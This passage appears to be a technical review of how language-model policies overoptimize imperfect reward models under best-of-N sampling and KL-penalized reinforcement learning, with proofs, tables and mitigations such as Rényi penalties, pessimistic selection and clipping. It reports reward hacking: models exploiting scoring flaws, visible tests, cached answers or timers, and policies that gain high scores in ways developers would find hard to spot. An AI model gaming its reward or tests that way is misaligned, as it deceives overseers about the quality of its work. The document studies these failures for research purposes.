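The Starling result matters most for the dispute about tails, because Kwa and colleagues found that the same reward model's scores were approximately normal on chat text. On programming tasks, picking the program Starling scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 points worse than picking one at random. The two tests used different kinds of text, so they don't contradict each other, but a reward model with approximately normal scores on one task can still be unsafe to optimize on another.

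Gui and colleagues also checked whether the spread of the top scores, which can be measured without labels, predicts where a smaller N would do better. It was a poor guide, scoring 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top answers scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy scored 0.972, but these failures were too rare to establish which of the two is the better predictor.

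The top-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more of them ran without syntax errors, defined the requested function and included documentation. Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the high scores. The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus-7B's top four were 13 points better than average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points worse for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

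Changing how many answers count as "top" alters the result slightly. With the top two instead of the top four, one pair in graduate-level science also falls below average. With the top eight, Eurus-7B moves just above average. To check that the method can detect failure, Gui and colleagues included a crude rule based on verbosity, and its top answers were worse than average on all five tasks.

### A failure that came from the input format

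In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues tested values of N up to 256. A language model with 7 billion parameters generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 grade-school ones. Four newer reward models scored each answer both with and without the question. With the question included, none showed a statistically supported decline on either set.

One clear failure occurred when the reward models were given only the answer, without the question. With the Tulu-3 reward model, correctness on the competition problems was highest at N = 4 and fell 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When this model was also given the question, its top 1% of answers by score were 5.4 points more likely to be correct than average, but without the question they were 3.1 points less likely. These answers were also shorter and less likely to state a final result in the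 expected form.

The missing question doesn't fully explain the failure. In the answer-only version, the answer took the place of the user's message, a format the reward model doesn't normally receive. When Gui and colleagues restored the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, the best N rose to 96 and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Pairing the answers with the wrong questions gave a best N of 16, again with no clear decline afterward.

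The answer-only curve peaks at N = 3 by exact calculation, or about the 75th percentile of scores, so the scores stopped being useful well before the extreme tail. This experiment and the programming results suggest that reward models fail because they handle some inputs badly, not because rare, enormous errors ruin otherwise good scores.

### Correct and incorrect answers have different tails

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested much larger values of N. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. For large N, the heavier upper tail wins, which is the rule Gui and colleagues gave. A heavy-tailed score is therefore harmless if the heavy tail belongs to the correct answers.

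Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀ for correct and incorrect answers. The best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The two groups' best scores are then equal when

m₁ + s₁√(2 ln N) = m₀ + s₀√(2 ln N).

If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, solving for N gives the turnover point:

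N* = exp((m₁ − m₀)² / (2(s₀ − s₁)²)).

Beyond roughly this N, more draws favor incorrect answers. The formula is approximate and very sensitive to the difference in spread. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, N* is about 7 when the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.5 and about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

Yano and colleagues applied six leading open reward models to a dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem. The dataset covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and the language model that answered it, in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Their measurements imply the following shares of the four possible cases, with the second and third calculated by subtraction.

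| Correct answers' average score | Group with wider spread | Predicted effect of raising N | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Incorrect | Accuracy rises, then falls | 70.8% |
| Higher | Correct | Accuracy rises throughout | 18.1% |
| Lower | Incorrect | Accuracy falls throughout | 9.7% |
| Lower | Correct | Accuracy falls, then rises | 1.4% |

Yano and colleagues take the first row of the table below as evidence that harmful selection is frequent in practice. Yet average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for both reward models in the table, one from Skywork and one that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The table also gives accuracy on the problems where selection became harmful.

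| Reward model and problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, all | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Skywork 8B, harmful subset | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B, all | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Allen Institute 8B, harmful subset | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Accuracy can therefore collapse on some problems even while the average rises. The size of the collapse is uncertain because, with 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the result for each problem depends mostly on a few top-scoring answers. Selecting the problems that got worse will therefore make the decline look steep.

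The predicted decline is often absent partly because N* can be too large to reach. When applied to Skywork 8B's average scores for Llama 3 8B's answers, the formula gives a turnover near N = 125 on grade-school mathematics but near N = 25,000 on competition mathematics.

Another reason is that a wide spread doesn't always mean a long upper tail. On both of these problem sets, the incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side, and answers with very low scores are never chosen. The normal formula assumes the spread is the same on both sides, so it overstates the danger. But with answers from Pythia-12B, a weaker model, Skywork 8B's scores had a longer upper tail among incorrect answers and a longer lower tail among correct ones.

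Yano and colleagues also fitted nine types of distribution to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers, which provides some of the most direct evidence on whether errors are heavy-tailed. For incorrect answers scored by Skywork's Llama-based model, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 45% of problems, a Student-t on 48% and a skewed normal on 67%. For a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 23%, 27% and 43%. Allowing heavy tails, as the Student-t does, barely improved on the normal distribution, while allowing skew improved the fit a lot. The errors on incorrect answers therefore appear skewed more than heavy-tailed, although a test of the whole distribution isn't very sensitive to its most extreme values.

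### Verifiers and reinforcement learning

Many developers now train on verifiers, such as programs that run tests on code. A verifier that returns only pass or fail can't have heavy-tailed error, since its error never exceeds 1 point. It can still pass wrong outputs, but if it passes every correct output and only a few wrong ones, best-of-N picks at random among those that pass. Drawing more samples then doesn't make the chosen output less likely to be correct, because the share of correct outputs among those that pass stays the same.

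Reinforcement learning can raise the share of wrong outputs that pass, because it changes how often the policy produces such outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing AI systems, cites a benchmark that measures how often models exploit flaws in scoring. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this comparison suggestive because it covers only one family of models. It also mentions advanced models exploiting visible tests, reusing cached answers or manipulating a timer.

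In such cases the verifier's error depends strongly on true value, because the outputs it overrates are incorrect. A tail test on the base policy's scores wouldn't reveal how common these outputs become during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that a learned reward model's accuracy on the outputs used to train it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the outputs of a policy optimized against it.

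### What a finite test can't rule out

Even for best-of-N, where the policy stays fixed, a test at one value of N provides little evidence about much larger values. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores can affect the outcome only if at least one of the N draws falls there, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. The defect can therefore change the winner's expected true value by at most that probability times the range of V, which is a tighter limit than Gui and colleagues' simpler bound of Nδ times the range.

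For example, a defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result by at most 3% of the range of V at N = 32, 23% at N = 256, and almost the full range at N = 8,192. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

A best-of-N curve cannot prove that further selection is safe. For any N that a developer has tested, and any margin of error, Gui and colleagues construct a case whose curve matches the observed one within that margin but returns to the base policy's average at larger N. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers they have tested. On the harmful subset for Skywork 8B in Yano and colleagues' data, for example, accuracy was slightly higher at N = 256 than at N = 32, and the large drop came only after N = 1,024.

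Plots of the score distribution can also miss rare heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, one output in a million has such an error. A sample of 30,000 outputs, like the one Kwa and colleagues used, would have a 3% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million outputs.

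## Whether limiting optimization pressure prevents the failure

Because no finite test can rule out rare, very large errors, developers also limit how hard they optimize. In reinforcement learning, they usually do this with a penalty on KL divergence, which offers no guarantee when scores are heavy-tailed. Stricter penalties and more cautious selection rules can stop the score from growing without bound, but that doesn't by itself keep true value high.

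### Why training penalizes KL divergence

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, which usually resemble the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues say the KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the trained policy close to such outputs, where errors should be small. The objective is E[U] − β × KL, where KL is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its base probability. Some developers adjust β during training to hold KL near a target.

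Because of the logarithm, even very large increases in an output's probability add relatively little to the average. An output made 100 times as likely counts as 4.6 in the average each time the new policy produces it, and one made a trillion times as likely counts as only 27.6.

### A high score at almost no KL cost

Suppose the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Then, for any target mean and any positive KL budget, some other distribution of scores exceeds the target while its KL divergence stays under the budget (Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 1).

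To prove it, shift the scores so that their mean is zero, and choose a number c and a large threshold t. Then scale up the probabilities of all scores above t by the same factor, so that they total c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Scores above t average more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the new mean. Scaling down the rest hardly matters, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

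(c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost tends to zero as t grows. For an exponential tail with rate 1, the logarithm equals t and this policy's cost tends to c. For a normal tail, the logarithm grows roughly as t², so the cost rises with t.

The table applies this construction with c = 10 to scores that follow the power law P(U > x) = x^(−3).

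| Threshold t | Outputs above t, base policy | Outputs above t, new policy | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15.0 | 0.00003 |

The mean rises by 15 instead of 10 because scores above t average 1.5t under this power law. For comparison, best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 and raises the mean by only 0.3.

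The mean can even grow without limit while KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution by raising the total probability of scores above t to t^(−0.8). With the power law in the table and t = 10¹⁰, this raises the mean by 150 at a KL divergence of about 0.0000005.

### From scores to language models

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose scores only indirectly, by writing text one token at a time that the reward model scores once it is finished. As in the proof above, the probability of every finished text is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. The new policy then chooses each token with the probability it has under this new distribution, given the text so far. This policy produces exactly the new distribution of texts, and its KL divergence from the base policy equals the KL divergence between the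 two policies' score distributions. So if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

By Corollary 1, if true value V is light-tailed and reward-model error makes the score U heavy-tailed, the mean score can go to infinity as KL goes to zero, while expected V approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. In the table's third row, the new policy differs from the base policy on only about one output in 10,000, so if V lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most about 0.0001.

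If the true value V is heavy-tailed too, limiting KL divergence doesn't limit V's average. According to a reply under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an essay that preceded the paper, the averages of V and the error could then each be finite or infinite with almost no KL divergence.

### What a light tail changes

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light tails. If the base policy's scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the mean score, and the possible rise goes to zero with KL. This follows from a standard inequality, which holds for any λ above zero:

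new mean of U ≤ (KL + ln E[e^(λU)]) / λ,

where the average on the right is over the base policy's outputs. When scores are light-tailed, at least one λ makes that average finite. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of d can raise the mean by at most √(2d). That is 0.55 at the 0.15 in the table's second row, and a rise of 15 would require a KL divergence of 112.5.

By Theorem 4, the earlier result, expected true value grows without limit as β goes to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound. Under these conditions, the factor e^(U/β) favors V exactly as an error-free score would, provided the factor has a finite average.

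That condition leads to the same plateau as before. In the good-or-bad example, the best policy's share of good outputs is e^(1/β)/(1 + e^(1/β)), which is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.2. With normal error, a best policy exists for every β. With exponential error of rate 1, one exists only for β above 1, so the share stays below 0.73. With a heavy-tailed score, the average is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists and the objective has no upper limit.

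Error still reduces the gain in true value if developers fix the KL divergence instead of β. When V and X are normal with variance 1, half of the divergence goes to raising the error, so a KL divergence of 8 raises expected true value by 2.83, compared with 4 for an error-free score.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence will more likely both grow during training, which could allow true value to rise. Reinforcement learning also ordinarily reinforces only outputs that it has sampled, and in the table's third row, the base policy exceeds the threshold once in 10¹⁵ outputs. Kwa and colleagues did train a model to exploit an artificial heavy-tailed error, but that error depended on how often the word "the" appeared, so the model could increase it gradually.

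They still expect true value to end near the base policy's level in some common setups, such as a fixed KL target. Under that target, a policy can raise its score by improving its ordinary answers, exploiting the reward model more often, or exploiting it more severely. More severe exploitation can raise the score a lot while adding little KL divergence. For example, if 1% of outputs exceed t, raising t from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the score gain from 15 to about 1,500 but only doubles the KL divergence, from 0.15 to 0.29. Once exploitation is that severe, making it rarer would lose a lot of score, while letting ordinary answers slip back toward the base policy loses little score and leaves more KL divergence for exploitation.

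Another such setup maximizes a bounded function of the mean score, minus the KL penalty. Beyond some point, raising the mean adds almost nothing, so the best way to improve the objective is to reduce KL, which also returns true value to the base level.

Such a policy would be hard to recognize from its outputs, since it behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. The essay originally called recognizing it impossible. One commenter objected that the extreme scores would have to occur during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The essay now calls it "difficult", and the main worry given in the reply is future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

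### Penalties on large probability ratios

An alternative is to penalize the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, which is the chi-squared penalty apart from constants. In the table's third row, outputs above t become 10¹¹ times as likely, so the average ratio over the new policy's outputs is about 10 million, although the KL divergence is only 0.0024.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They prefer the chi-squared penalty because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy:

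average size of error under the new policy ≤ √(average ratio × mean squared error under the base policy).

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the base policy and the average ratio is 25, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.5. Any rise in the mean score larger than the errors could produce is then a real improvement. The inequality doesn't require independence, so it also holds when errors are concentrated on bad outputs.

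Their penalty adds a KL term to the chi-squared one. Under this penalty, the best policy can make an output at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the original model, where R is the range of the scores. Under KL alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). For R = 10 and β = 1, the limits are roughly 11 and 22,000. They built the penalty into a method that trains directly on human comparisons, and proved that the method competes with any policy the training data cover well. However, the bound in their proof contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5.

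Rényi divergence of order α generalizes both penalties. It approaches KL as α approaches 1 and is a logarithmic form of chi-squared at α = 2. Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that the best policy under a Rényi limit normally gives zero probability to outputs whose score U is below some threshold s, and multiplies the probabilities of the others by a factor proportional to (U − s)^(1/(α − 1)). This factor grows much more slowly with U than the exponential factor under KL.

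The paper also proves that if the score's tail is no heavier than e^(−x^k), up to scale, limiting the Rényi divergence to D keeps the mean score from rising by more than a constant plus a multiple of (D + another constant)^(1/k). This theorem doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier. For them, repeating the calculation of Theorem 1 with a Rényi divergence of order α shows that the construction fails only if the tail exponent a is at least α/(α − 1). The construction therefore still works at order 2 when a is below 2, and at order 4 when a is below 1.33.

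In the paper's experiments, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off.

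A second experiment replaced the artificial tails with a real weakness in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which overrates some token sequences, many of them nonsensical. The policy learned to produce these sequences. Training used 5,000 prompts with eight attempts each, and a separate reward model scored the decoded text. Under KL, the optimized score kept rising while the separate model's score rose and then fell. Under orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then leveled off.

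These results favor Rényi penalties, but both experiments used β = 1 for every penalty. For the same policy change, a higher-order divergence is at least as large as KL, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A larger β might have helped the KL runs too.

### Best-of-N as a built-in limit

Best-of-N already caps the probability ratio, because drawing N outputs can't make any output more than N times as likely. A harmful output that the base policy produces once in a billion draws appears at most once in a million under best-of-1,000. Best-of-N could produce the policy in the table's third row only if N were at least 10¹¹. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends this kind of cap as a remedy and compares it to quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the base policy's outputs.

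The cap explains why, for tails like e^(−x^k), the winning score grows no faster than a power of ln N. But limiting the score doesn't preserve true value. In the good-or-bad example with power-law error, the winner of best-of-1,000,000 has a 51% chance of being good. Replacing each score with its logarithm lowers the winner's typical score from about 110 to about 4.7 but doesn't change that chance.

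### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-N uses one number both to find good outputs and to limit the damage from error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why this is a problem. They measure how much true value a method loses relative to some better policy. For best-of-N, the loss is at most about

R × C × (a logarithmic factor) / N + √(N × mean squared error),

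up to constants, where C is the average ratio between the better policy's probabilities and the base policy's, taken over the better policy's outputs. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the draws. The second term grows tenfold as N goes from 100 to 10,000.

This growth can happen. Suppose one output in N is overrated by ε√N and the rest have no error. The mean squared error is ε², yet best-of-N has a 63% chance of drawing the overrated output. The earlier guarantee from Afrin and Shihab grows only as √(ln N) because it assumes sub-Gaussian errors, which rule out this case.

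Their alternative, called pessimistic selection, applies the chi-squared penalty without any training:

1. Draw N outputs and use their scores to calculate a cutoff.
2. Go through the draws and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
3. Return the first accepted output, or one more random draw if none is accepted.

A higher score makes an output more likely to be selected, but the top-scoring output is no longer selected automatically. A separate parameter β controls how strongly selection favors high scores, so N can grow without making selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β and any sufficiently large N, the loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. With the best β, the limit is proportional to the root-mean-square error ε, which they prove is the best possible rate. Best-of-N can do no better than ε^(2/3)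 in general, even with the ideal N. If ε is 0.001, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The measured benefit is smaller. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base policy, the small model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Grade-school math, pessimistic | Grade-school math, best-of-N | Competition math, pessimistic | Competition math, best-of-N |
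|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The only clear difference is the first row's result on grade-school math, where pessimistic selection avoided a loss that occurred with best-of-N and the smallest reward model. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method because it uses the best β in each case but keeps N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. In practice, the ideal β depends on C and the reward model's error, and developers would have to estimate both.

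### Caution that adapts to each prompt

Pessimistic selection can waste a good reward model by making mediocre outputs too likely to be selected. *Best-of-Tails* therefore sets the degree of caution separately for each prompt. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, estimates tail heaviness by applying a Hill estimator to the top few, and chooses a weighting between exponential, which corresponds to a KL penalty, and linear, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. With one typical setting, an output that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weighting, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear weighting.

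The method uses the linear weighting when it estimates a heavy tail, which in this paper means that many bounded scores lie near the maximum. Those scores could belong to excellent answers or overrated ones, and the scores alone don't show which. So the method's results aren't evidence about the heavy-tailed errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-N often lost true value at large N, and pessimistic selection stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher true value than pessimistic selection and did not decline at large N. According to the paper, the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, the formula linking the estimate to the weighting is a heuristic, and developers have extra settings to tune.

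### Budget caps from labeled answers

A simpler option for developers who can check some answers is to stop at the N where true value peaks. Gui and colleagues tested this on their 65 pairs of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. They split each pair's prompts in half. If the four top-scoring answers in one half were correct less often than average, they capped N at the value that worked best in that half, then measured the effect on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32.

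Across all 65 pairs, the caps raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Almost all of this gain came from the six programming pairs with bad top answers, where correctness rose by an average of 9.2 points. A softer version of best-of-N, which chooses at random but favors higher ranks, did about as well, with gains of 0.68 points across all pairs and 9.2 points on those six.

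The caps are based on measured true value, so they work whether the cause is a heavy tail or dependence between error and value. But they require labeled answers for each task, and they provide no evidence about values of N above 32. They also can't improve a poor reward model. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, the best N on programming tasks was 1, which means not using the reward model.

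### Clipping the scores

The most direct defense against enormous scores is to cap them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. If developers clip the power-law scores at 100, raising the mean by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least about 1.6, whereas without clipping the required divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero.

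Clipping can also help best-of-N, because it creates ties. In the good-or-bad example with power-law error, if every score is clipped at 2, best-of-1,000 chooses at random among the outputs that scored 2 or more, and 89% of those are good. Without clipping, the winner is good 59% of the time. With a higher clipping level of 20 and a very large N, however, the winner would be good only 54% of the time. A smooth function that squeezes scores into a fixed range without creating ties would not change the winner, because it preserves the ranking.

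If true value is heavy-tailed, clipping discards information that matters. Kwa and colleagues point out that their stock-trading agent would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its rewards were bounded. Suppose developers clip rewards to between −$100 and $100. A trade with a 90% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $1 million then has an average clipped reward of $80, but its true average is a loss of $99,910. Clipping is safer where very large scores are known to be errors or where their exact size doesn't matter. Researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.
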